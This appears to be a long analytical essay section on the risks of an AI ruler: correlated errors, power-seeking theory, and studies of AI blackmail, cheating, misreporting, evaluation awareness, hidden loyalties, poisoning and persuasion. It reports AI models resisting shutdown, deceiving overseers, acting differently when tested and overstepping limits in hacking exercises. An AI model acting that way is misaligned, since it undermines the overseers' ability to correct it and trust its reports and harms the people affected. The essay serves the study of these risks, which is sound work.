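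An AI could avoid this problem by using more information than rankings contain. Yudkowsky's proposal does this by taking the strength of people's wishes into account. But the AI then has to compare how strongly different people feel, and choosing a common scale is a value judgement. Elections can also measure strength of preference, by asking voters to score the options. Yudkowsky's AI may also decline to act where wishes conflict, but a government still needs a budget, and keeping last year's is also a choice. A ruler that picks flood defences may have calculated correctly, but it would be mistaken if it thought it had found what the people want.

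### Hard problems and easy mistakes

These errors come from the difficulty of governing, but AI systems also fail at easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and each model attempted each question six times. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. The paper also estimated how often a model would get all four variants right four times in a row. On this measure the same five models averaged 85.8 percent, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4.

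The test does not show that people are more reliable than models. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the results overstate how often models fail in everyday use. Human volunteers, working without tools, got 90.8 percent right on a single try at one question from each group, which is lower than the best models scored. Nobody tested whether the volunteers could get sixteen answers right in a row.

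The pattern of an AI's mistakes is more worrying for a government than their number. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8 percent on one try and 97.5 percent when it had to answer each question correctly four times. It mostly failed the same questions every time, so asking it again would rarely have exposed a mistake. People and models also did badly on different tasks. The volunteers did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while counting objects was easy for people and hard for models. An official who checked an AI's work where people usually make mistakes would often check the wrong parts.

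In 8 percent of the wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question, or accepted a false premise, and missed the detail that mattered. A ruler could likewise mishandle a bank failure that differed from a textbook case in one important respect. A superintelligence should make fewer such mistakes than the models of 2026. But models of the same generation also produce research-level mathematics, so skill at hard problems is poor evidence of reliability on easy ones.

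### Why one ruler's mistake reaches everyone

If 50 regional governments each have an independent 10 percent chance of getting a new policy badly wrong, five regions will suffer on average. A single AI ruler that decides for all 50 and has only a 2 percent chance of error would harm one region on average, but any error would hit all 50 at once. For school timetables, the lower average is probably worth that risk. It may not be for the food supply, because a country can help five hungry regions much more easily than it can recover from hunger everywhere.

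A uniform policy also makes a mistake harder to notice, because there is no region with a different policy to compare against. Takahashi (2026), in *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others*, calls the variety in how people think "distributed error detection". He warns that if one way of reasoning becomes complete enough, everyone stops noticing the errors it can't detect. His argument is theoretical, but the same problem occurs in medicine, where it is hard to tell whether a treatment works if every patient receives it.

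A sensible AI ruler could try different policies in different regions, which would catch many prediction errors. Such trials would be less useful for catching mistaken aims, because the same ruler would define success in every region. Giving each region its own copy of the AI would not solve this problem if the copies had the same faults.

### The error rate of human governments

Supporters of handover can reply that an AI ruler's error rate should be compared with that of human governments, not with perfection. Almost everything that can mislead an AI ruler also misleads human ones. Lucas was criticising human economists, whose models had led people to believe that permanent inflation would bring permanent prosperity. Ministries set targets that schools and hospitals learn to game, and they choose policies whose benefits have been overestimated. Arrow's theorem applies to every parliament.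 If an AI made these kinds of mistake half as often, it would be odd to reject it because it still made some.

The reply answers the objection that the possibility of error rules out an AI ruler, but it does not show that an AI would err less often. No AI has governed a country, and an AI's record as an adviser would be weak evidence about new policies of its own. The harm from errors also depends on how many people each one affects and how long it lasts. Suppose a human government gets 10 percent of its major decisions wrong and takes four years to reverse each mistake. An AI that got only 2 percent wrong would do as much harm if its mistakes were equally serious and lasted 20 years. How long they lasted would depend largely on whether people could still overrule or remove the AI.

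## Self-interest: why an AI ruler might have aims of its own

An AI ruler that wanted the same results as its people would want them to find and undo its mistakes, but one with aims of its own might prefer that they didn't. Few people would deliberately build a ruler with its own aims for a whole country, so anyone who predicts one has to explain where those aims would come from. They might follow from having any goal at all, arise by accident in training, result from holding power, or be put there by someone with access to the system.

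### Goals that serve almost any other goal

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even a chess-playing robot would resist shutdown and try to acquire more resources unless its designers took special care. It could do this without fearing death, by working out that it wins no games while it is off and more games with a faster computer. It would also protect its goal of winning, because it would judge any change by that goal, and it would win fewer games if its owners reprogrammed it to play badly.

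Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent system need not have wise or kind aims. It also argues that very different final goals lead to the same instrumental goals, which an agent seeks because they help with almost any further aim. These include surviving, keeping its goals unchanged, thinking better, improving its technology and gaining more resources.

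An AI ruler whose final goal is to reduce child deaths would have a reason to stay in office, because losing office would stop its work and a successor might care more about roads. It would also have a reason to postpone an audit that took it offline for a month, if it estimated that more children would die as a result. Neither reason is selfish in the ordinary sense, and the public might even benefit if the ruler's goal matches what the public wants. But if the goal is slightly wrong, and the ruler counts only the deaths that hospitals record, it has just as much reason to stay in office and more reason to avoid an audit that might lead people to correct its goal.

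Alexander Turner and colleagues turned the idea into theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They model the world as a finite set of states. In each state the agent receives a reward and chooses an action, which determines the next state or the odds of each possible one. The agent always knows which state it is in, and it follows the plan with the highest expected total reward. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The power of a state *s* is then how well such an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

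power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the highest total reward available from *s* onwards. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in *s*, because no choice made there can affect it. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

Suppose a ruler can accept shutdown, which leads to one permanent state, or stay on and later settle permanently in any of nine others. It cares almost entirely about the long run, so its discount factor γ is close to 1. If the rewards of the ten final states are independent draws from the same distribution, each state is equally likely to be the best, so staying on is optimal for nine reward functions in ten. Turner and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming independent draws. They take any reward function and consider every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. If the options after one action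 include a copy of the options after another, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the first action as favour the second.

Developers do not choose rewards at random, however. A company that trains an AI to accept shutdown is aiming for the one reward function in ten that favours this, and the number of others has little bearing on whether it succeeds. Turner and colleagues also acknowledge that trained systems rarely behave optimally. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimal behaviour and covered any decision-maker that people can redirect towards different outcomes by changing its settings. But this result still counts possible settings, and training is not equally likely to produce each one.

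In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests Bostrom's list by asking which choices rationality makes more likely in a perfectly rational agent with randomly selected desires. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, keep the agent's desires as they are, or allow more choices later. He finds no bias towards the other items on the list, such as self-improvement or gathering resources, and concludes that his results give at best weak support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

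Gallow's result is less reassuring about AI rulers than about chess robots. A ruler that stays in office has more choices later than one that steps down, and a parliament that rewrites an AI's mandate is trying to change its desires. The biases that survive Gallow's criticism would therefore make a ruler reluctant to leave office or have its mandate changed. Neither he nor Turner can show how strong that reluctance would be in a real system, because it depends on what else the system has learned to care about.

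### What training leaves behind

Developers cannot program an AI's aims directly, so they adjust a neural network until its behaviour scores well. Different sets of aims can produce the same scores. A model that aims to help people and a model that aims to score well may behave identically until they face a situation their training never covered.

In 2025 Anthropic placed 16 models from several companies in simulated offices to look for "agentic misalignment", in which an AI agent chooses to do harm in order to reach its goals or avoid replacement. In the best-known scenario, the agent read in a company's emails that an executive was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96 percent of runs. The people were fictional, and the scenario left the agent few other ways to avoid being shut down. Still, Claude misbehaved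 more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test, which is hard to explain if it was only playing along with a test.

Such tests exaggerate self-interest if they count agents that do harm by mistake. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses a scenario in which an agent can enter a code that stops a rescue and leaves a person to die. A run counts as harmful only if the agent understood what the code would do, so an agent that entered it thinking it would send help has made an error.

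Many cases fall between a mistake and a deliberate choice. *AM-Bench* (2026), a later set of tests, also graded how well agents understood and justified what they did. When GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and some other recent models misbehaved, their reasoning was more often partial than full. One agent knew that an old system was still reachable and gave sensible efficiency reasons for using it, but never acknowledged that this might be unapproved or deceptive. An AI ruler could likewise gradually come to put its own convenience first without planning to. The same tests show how fast models have improved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 7 percent of its responses, and its successor, Sonnet 4.6, in 0.2 percent.

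*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains part of that improvement. It attributes the blackmail mainly to a gap in Claude's training, rather than to anything in the training that rewarded blackmail. Almost all of Claude 4's training in good conduct consisted of conversations in which it had no tools to use. When the test put it in charge of an email account, it fell back on what it had learned from its original training text about how an AI behaves in a dramatic story, much of which came from science fiction. In line with this explanation, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

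Kutasov and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, training Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in situations that closely resembled the tests. The tests covered blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, and the model's average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with nearly three times as much of this material it fell to about 1 percent.

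A much smaller set of examples did equally well, though in these a user faced the ethical dilemma and the AI only gave advice. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, the rate went back up to 19 percent. In other experiments, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail.

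These results count against the idea that AI systems have a fixed drive to survive at other people's expense, since any drive that stories and advice columns can mostly remove is weak. But the results also show that a model can pick up bad aims from fiction without anyone intending it, and that a model with such aims may still score well on a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios like the test and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. An AI that took over a government would face such situations much of the time.

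Some Anthropic researchers sound more hopeful than others that alignment training will carry over to new situations. Kutasov and colleagues found training that carried over to very different situations, though they tested it mainly on smaller and older models, and they describe the alignment of superintelligence as unsolved. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts could be right if some kinds of training carry over and most do not. It would then matter which kind an AI ruler's developers had used, and outsiders would find that hard to check.

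In 2025 Anthropic wrote that it had seen no agentic misalignment in real use, but by December 2026 Lindsey was listing cyber attacks by Claude and other systems on real people and computers, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Claude models being tested without their usual cyber safeguards broke into real systems. It attributes the break-ins to poor security, motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. None of these causes requires a wish to survive or to rule, and the behaviour seems closer to that of an official who will ruin a town to meet a target.

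Some simulated cases involve motives beyond the assigned task. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on an experiment that would remove an AI's ability to report on itself. The scenario gave Gemini a record of objecting to the experiment on the AI's behalf, and in 19 of 20 runs it interfered, often in secret. Most of the other models also interfered in some runs, but nearly always openly. Because the scenario supplied the record of objections and the researchers had searched for situations that would produce such failures, the figures don't measure how often this would happen in ordinary work. The results still show that a model can put a cause of its own, such as the interests of AIs, above its instructions.

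Current models do not seem to be mostly self-serving. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, posting as evhub (2025), judged most of them to be pretty well aligned. He thought the choice between trusting the extrapolated wishes of Claude 3 Opus and those of a median human was close, but would probably pick Claude. He was still very worried about future systems. According to a passage of Claude's constitution reproduced in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), safety takes priority over Claude's own ethics mainly because Anthropic fears that its attempt to give Claude good values will fail.

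### Zhou's coalition of wills

Jack Despain Zhou thinks the attempt has to fail. In his November 2026 essay, he argues that every person, group and AI is a "coalition of wills wrestling for control" and that no complex mind is fully aligned even with itself. He infers that neither a person nor humanity has a single set of wishes for a ruler to carry out, so he rejects Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. He adds that everyone who seeks power puts their own interests first, whatever they say about other people's interests. He concludes that no ruler could deserve authority over all these wills and that nobody would owe it allegiance.

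The idea of a coalition fits trained systems fairly well. Claude Sonnet 4's conduct changed depending on the name in the scenario. Kutasov and colleagues also found a gap between what a model reports as Claude's beliefs and what it reports as its own, and the gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5. A system like this may have several sets of aims, and a new situation may bring out one that no test had revealed. This weakens the premise that people could verify an AI's aims before a handover.

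Zhou's claim that power-seekers serve themselves first is harder to apply. If someone's interests are whatever they want, the claim is true by definition, even of a saint. If interests mean wealth, safety and status, the claim describes a strong tendency among human leaders, with exceptions such as Cincinnatus, who resigned once the crisis was over. But that tendency is found among people who fought to get power, whereas an AI could be handed power without ever having sought it. An AI would also have no children to enrich and no home region to favour.

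Kutasov and colleagues quote an agent that was instructed to serve American interests and chose blackmail because it reasoned that it could no longer serve them after a shutdown. That is closer to fanaticism about a task than to selfishness, although in the 2025 tests the threat of replacement was sometimes enough to prompt blackmail without any conflict over goals. The distinction matters for prevention, because a developer can change an agent's task more easily than a person can stop being selfish, though it may matter little to the person being threatened.

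Part of Zhou's argument applies even if the ruler is selfless. He holds that people's wills conflict in ways no diplomacy can settle, so a permanent settlement creates permanent losers, who are right to resist. In the earlier example of the budget surplus, whichever option the ruler chose, two thirds of people would have preferred something else. Even a selfless ruler would have to take sides, and the people it decided against every year could reasonably treat it as their opponent. But this is an argument against permanent settlements, and it would not apply in the same way to an AI whose mandate people could revoke.

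### Does selfishness need evolution?

*Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, is a well-known reply to fears of a power-hungry AI. Zador and LeCun argue that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to survive or dominate. Humans have these drives because they descend from social animals for whom survival and status meant more offspring. AI systems did not evolve this way, so in their view AI will lack the drives unless somebody builds them in.

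The reply answers a simple analogy between AIs and ambitious people, but not Omohundro's argument, in which the chess robot resists shutdown because it has calculated that it would win fewer games. It also leaves out that language models start by imitating an enormous amount of writing by humans, whose drives evolved. That writing includes office politics, court memoirs and novels about machines that resist being shut down. If Kutasov and colleagues are right about the blackmail, the models picked up something like a survival drive from it.

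Selection could also act on AIs directly. Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that companies and armies will keep and copy the systems that do best in competition, and that these may be systems that gain influence and are hard to replace. But selection can also produce obedience. Over thousands of years, breeders mostly got dogs that are willing to obey, because they decided which dogs had puppies. People who choose among rival AI models have the same kind of control for now, but they would lose it if an AI ruler chose its own successor.

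### What the office rewards

Even selfish human rulers often build roads and keep order. The economists Martin McGuire and Mancur Olson explain why in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (1996). A bandit passing through a village takes everything he can carry, but if he settles there, greed leads him to behave somewhat like a government. He keeps other thieves out and takes only part of each harvest, because he would end up with less if people had nothing to gain and stopped planting.

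In a simple version of their model, people produce 1 when there is no tax and 1 − *t* at a tax rate of *t*, because tax discourages work. A ruler who lives on taxes collects *t*(1 − *t*), which is 0.24 at a rate of 40 percent, 0.25 at 50 percent and 0.24 at 60 percent. The ruler therefore limits the rate to 50 percent, and the country produces half of what it could.

Now suppose that the ruler also owns a share *s* of private income. After tax, private income is (1 − *t*) × (1 − *t*), so the ruler receives:

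t(1 − t) + s(1 − t)²

This is highest where 1 − 2*t* − 2*s*(1 − *t*) = 0, which gives:

t = (1 − 2s)/(2 − 2s)

With a quarter of private income, the ruler lowers the tax rate to a third. With half, it stops taxing altogether.

| Ruler's share of private income | Tax rate | Output | Ruler receives | Everyone else keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
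| 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In all three rows the ruler ends up with half of the output, but output is larger when the ruler has a larger stake in what people earn. McGuire and Olson use this to explain why a democratic majority, which earns much of a country's income, should tax less than a dictator. An AI earns no wages, but training it to care about people's prosperity would give it a similar stake.

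The model also explains why a selfish ruler provides services. A ruler that takes half of output will pay for a school costing 1 if the school raises output by more than 2. It will do this even if it does not like children, as long as it needs what they will produce as adults.

An AI ruler with robots might not need it. Income from machines does not by itself change the ruler's best tax rate. A ruler that receives a fixed amount *M* from automated factories collects *M* + *t*(1 − *t*), which is still highest when *t* is one half. The danger comes when people and machines compete for the same land and electricity. In the first row of the table, the ruler gets 1/4 from letting people use these resources, so it gains by moving them off the land if machines there would bring it more than 1/4. That threshold rises to 1/3 if the ruler has a quarter share of private income, and to 1/2 if it has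 a half share. Sufficiently productive machines would exceed all of these thresholds, so people would be safe only if the ruler valued them for something other than their output.

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, makes a related argument about human elites. Until now, capital has needed workers, and a country's wealth and military strength have depended on its population. Capable AI and robots would end this dependence, and elites would lose their reason to pay for public education or a basic income. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely but catastrophic outcome. The argument also applies to an AI ruler, except that some human elites might still feel they belong to the same nation as everyone else.

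Soldiers and officials are a second restraint. In Gultasli's interview *Tom Davidson*, Davidson, an AI governance researcher, points out that subordinates can refuse illegal orders and that civil servants can stall orders they think may be illegal. In August 1991 elite Soviet troops declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. Davidson warns that developers could build AI workers to completely obey whoever directs them. An AI ruler with such workers could have orders carried out that any human army would refuse.

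States that live on oil are a rough guide to how governments behave when they need their taxpayers less. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries and found that oil wealth went with less democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found no such effect within individual countries. Norway stayed democratic after it found oil. The evidence is too mixed to show that independence from taxpayers corrupts governments that were already accountable. Oil states also still need human soldiers and engineers, so they provide little evidence about a ruler that needs neither.

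An AI would not reach that position quickly, because people would still have to build its chips and repair its power stations until robots could do the work. The model also assumes that the ruler wants income. An AI that wanted nothing for itself would gain nothing by exploiting or neglecting people. Ruling therefore cannot make an AI self-interested, but it can remove the restraints on any self-interest left over from training. A human dictator with bad aims has to keep most people alive and working, whereas an AI with equally bad aims might not have to.

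### Serving somebody else

A perfectly obedient AI could still rule in the interest of the people it obeys. This requires no theory about machine motives, because the motives are human. Anthropic, for example, openly lists itself among Claude's "principals", the parties whose instructions Claude should act on, alongside the businesses that build on Claude and the people who use it. That is reasonable for a commercial product, but if such a product governed a country, the public would want to know whose instructions came first when the government considered a tax on AI companies.

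Hidden loyalties are more dangerous. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe them in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). The leaders of a company or government, or a few insiders with enough access, could train a system to appear to serve everyone while it secretly advanced their interests. If that system helped to build the next one, it could pass the loyalty on. A conspirator in an ordinary government has to win over many officials, any of whom might reveal the plot, but a conspirator under an AI ruler would have to compromise only one system.

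Outsiders might manage something similar through data poisoning, which means planting material in a model's training text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Alexandra Souly and colleagues, 2025) found that a small number of planted documents could give a model a hidden response to a trigger phrase, and that larger models did not require many more. The response was only gibberish, which is very different from loyalty to a person. But *Sleeper Agents* (Evan Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) found that standard safety training often failed to remove a hidden harmful behaviour that had been deliberately trained into models.

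Auditors can sometimes discover a model's hidden objective. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue such an objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's inner workings and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only question the model, failed. Citizens would be in much the same position as the fourth team unless the law gave someone they trusted the access the other three had.

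## Lying and manipulation: what a ruler can do to the people who judge it

In a country governed by an AI, most people would know the AI's record mainly from what it told them. Parliament would rely on the AI's own figures about the river, the budget and last year's mistakes when it voted each spring on whether to renew the arrangement. An AI whose aims differed even slightly from the public's would have a reason to slant those figures.

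### What a biased expert can credibly say

Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) introduced the standard economic model of advice from an expert who knows more than the listener and wants something different. In the model, the listener cannot check the advice, the expert faces no penalty for false statements, and each side knows what the other wants.

Suppose the danger from a river is a number *x* between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Parliament does not know *x*, but the AI does. Parliament wants its spending on flood defences, *y*, to equal *x*. The AI wants spending to be higher by a fixed amount *b*, perhaps because its data centres stand on the flood plain. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between spending and its ideal, so parliament loses (*y* − *x*)² and the AI loses (*y* − *x* − *b*)².

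If parliament believed the AI's figure, the AI would add *b* to it. Parliament would expect this and subtract *b*, so the AI would add more, and no exact figure could stay believable. Rough grades such as "low" and "high" can stay believable, because the AI can then exaggerate only by a whole grade, which usually leads to more spending than even the AI wants.

To find the grades, suppose the AI reports only which interval the danger lies in, and parliament spends the midpoint of that interval. When the danger is exactly on the boundary between two intervals, the AI must be indifferent between them, or it would misreport dangers close to the boundary. If the lower interval has width *L* and the upper one has width *U*, the midpoints lie *L*/2 below the boundary and *U*/2 above it. The AI's ideal is *b* above the boundary. The two midpoints are equally far from that ideal when:

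L/2 + b = U/2 − b, which gives U = L + 4b

Each grade is therefore wider than the one below it by 4*b*. If the lowest grade has width *w*, then *N* grades together cover *Nw* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, and this has to equal 1. Since *w* must be positive, the AI can use *N* grades only if:

2N(N − 1)b < 1

At a bias of 0.05, this allows three grades. "Low" covers dangers up to 0.13, "medium" runs from there to 0.47, and "high" covers everything above, so the AI's reports are vaguest about the most dangerous rivers. At a bias of 0.25 or more, even two grades are impossible, and parliament learns nothing from the AI, although both want to spend more on dangerous rivers than on safe ones.

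| AI's bias *b* | Grades | Parliament's typical error with advice | Error if the AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

(The typical error is the square root of the average squared error.)

The last column shows that in every row parliament would do better to let the AI decide than to ask for its advice, because the AI uses everything it knows when it decides for itself. The economist Wouter Dessein made this argument about companies in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002). The argument holds only if parliament knows that the bias is small. An AI with a hidden bias of 0.4 would miss by 0.4 every time, which is worse than the 0.29 by which parliament would miss with no information.

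The AI does not deceive parliament in this model, because parliament knows the AI's bias and understands what each grade means. Deception requires a listener who is wrong about the speaker's aims. For example, if parliament believed that the AI had no bias, the AI could add 0.05 to every figure and get exactly the spending it wanted.

### Lies told for the public's good

A ruler with no private aims might still lie if it thought people would misuse the truth. Plato compares useful falsehoods to medicine, which only doctors may handle. In his founding myth, a god mixed gold into the souls of those fit to rule, silver into their helpers, and iron and bronze into farmers and craftsmen. Socrates, who proposes the story, hopes that even the rulers will believe it.

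The *Republic* also contains a less famous and more practical lie. The rulers want the best citizens to have the most children, so they hold a lottery for partners and secretly rig it. The losers blame bad luck instead of the rulers. The rulers mean well by Plato's standards, but the trick works because people don't know that anyone made a decision they could object to.

Utilitarians, who judge actions by their effect on everyone's wellbeing, face a version of the same temptation. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick accepted that it could be right to do something in secret that it would be wrong to recommend openly. He added that this opinion might be best kept fairly quiet. The philosopher Bernard Williams called this arrangement "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. A small elite calculates consequences, while everyone else lives by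 simpler moral beliefs that the elite finds useful. Williams objected that such a system cannot be open with the people who live under it about how it works.

An AI ruler would have many occasions for lies of this kind. Suppose it knows that a bank is weak but will recover if depositors stay calm. Telling the truth would cause a run and destroy the bank, so the ruler announces that the bank is sound. Human central bankers face the same choice, and one reason for them to be honest is that nobody will believe their next reassurance if this one proves false. That reason weakens as the liar gets better at avoiding discovery. Supporters of handover who think only results matter would also find it hard to object to a lie that saved the bank.

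### Cheating, and owning up to it

Current evidence is mostly about cheating, which is related to lying but distinct from it. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios across 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent.

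In one case, an agent had to free up space in file storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The deletion counts as cheating, while the missing report is closer to deception, though it could also mean that the agent did not realise it had done anything wrong. The score is the share of runs with cheating, so a model that cheats and admits it scores as badly as one that cheats and conceals it. The wide range of scores does show that advanced AI has no fixed rate of cheating.

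The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, went further and asked models about their own conduct. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers hacking exercises in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters without breaking set rules. Every model broke the rules some of the time. When asked afterwards, the models did not reliably admit it. They described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, and often described it as allowed.

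AISI does not conclude that the models meant to deceive anyone, since some may have misunderstood the rules. A model that believes its action was permitted is not lying when it says so. But in some runs, a model wrote out the question of whether a step would be cheating and then took it anyway. If that model later denied cheating, the denial would be hard to explain as a misunderstanding. AISI found no clear link between how capable a model is and how often it cheats, and thinks training matters a great deal.

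There is also some evidence of outright false statements. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum user peralice (2026) tested Fable 5.2 on tasks designed to tempt models into cheating. Automatic graders marked some runs as cheating, but Fable's own account was so convincing that peralice at first suspected the graders. A closer look showed that the numbers Fable reported using differed slightly from those in its code, and the differences mattered. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it tentative. It is still a small example of what an overseer of an AI ruler would face, because a person who knew what to look for initially believed the AI over accurate evidence.

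The most serious case happened outside a simulation. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without its usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm followed. A fake account misrepresents who is speaking, and several together create a false impression of public demand. An AI ruler could create the same impression by inventing citizens.

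Mythos 5 may have thought that the maintainer was part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The paper found similar results in models from other companies. The opening section suggested inferring a machine's beliefs from the estimates it acts on. These models are hard to classify by that standard because they act on one view and state another. It is unclear whether they are deceiving their overseers or have no settled belief to report.

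### Models that suspect a test

People would want to test an AI's honesty before letting it govern, but they would learn little from the test if the AI behaved differently afterward. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The suspicion was reasonable, since AISI was testing the model, and it does not amount to lying. The figure does not show whether the suspicion changed the model's behavior.

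Anthropic has come closer to measuring how evaluation awareness affects behaviour. It examined audit transcripts with tools for reading a model's internal states, and a judge then scored how much each state affected what the model did. In 43 percent of transcripts, Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and this affected a substantive choice, compared with 32 percent for the earlier Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises Anthropic for saying little about whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

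Experiments that vary what a model is told about the test can answer that question, but their results so far conflict. In an environment where Fable 5.2 often cheated, peralice added a line telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent.

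Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI found a different pattern in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), which compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose changed its performance substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

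The two findings may be compatible. The line peralice added described the benchmark as a measure of behaviour, which strongly hints at its purpose. If an AI's behaviour depends on knowing the purpose of a test, the proposal to try out an AI as an adviser before making it a ruler has a weakness. A superintelligent adviser would know that it was on probation and what its supervisors hoped to see, and after a permanent handover it would know that the probation had ended. Good conduct on probation would still be evidence, but mostly of how the AI behaves when people can dismiss it.

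### How well AI persuades

Gray Swan also publishes scores for two habits close to manipulation. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, and dark patterns are tricks that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0 percent for sycophancy and 30.7 percent for dark patterns. These habits are more typical of high-pressure selling than of ruling, so political persuasion is a better guide to what a ruler could do.

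Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran the largest experiments on political persuasion by AI, published in *Science* as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, and rated their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100. When the researchers combined the most effective techniques, a conversation moved people by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 points if they initially disagreed. A month after talking to one of the models, people in a follow-up kept between 36 and 42 percent of the original change.

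The model's size and its knowledge of the individual mattered less than many people had feared. Tailoring the arguments to a person added less than one point. Extra training for persuasion increased the effect by up to 51 percent, and the choice of instructions increased it by up to 27 percent. The most effective instruction was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence.

The techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In the most persuasive set-up, about 30 percent of the checkable claims were inaccurate. In the same way, a ruler that trained itself to win approval, and kept whatever worked, could become less truthful without deciding to lie.

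Hause Lin and colleagues studied real elections in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, which appeared in *Nature* the same week. Before the 2024 American election, about 2,300 people talked to a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of television advertisements tested in earlier elections. The pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments with about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles, the models moved voters who opposed their candidate by around 10 points. In all three countries, the models that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

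Much of this was not manipulation by the definition in the opening section, because people knew they were talking to an AI and it gave them reasons. But a model in Hackenburg's most persuasive set-up made more than 20 checkable claims in a conversation, far more than anyone can look up while chatting, so people were accepting claims they had no time to check.

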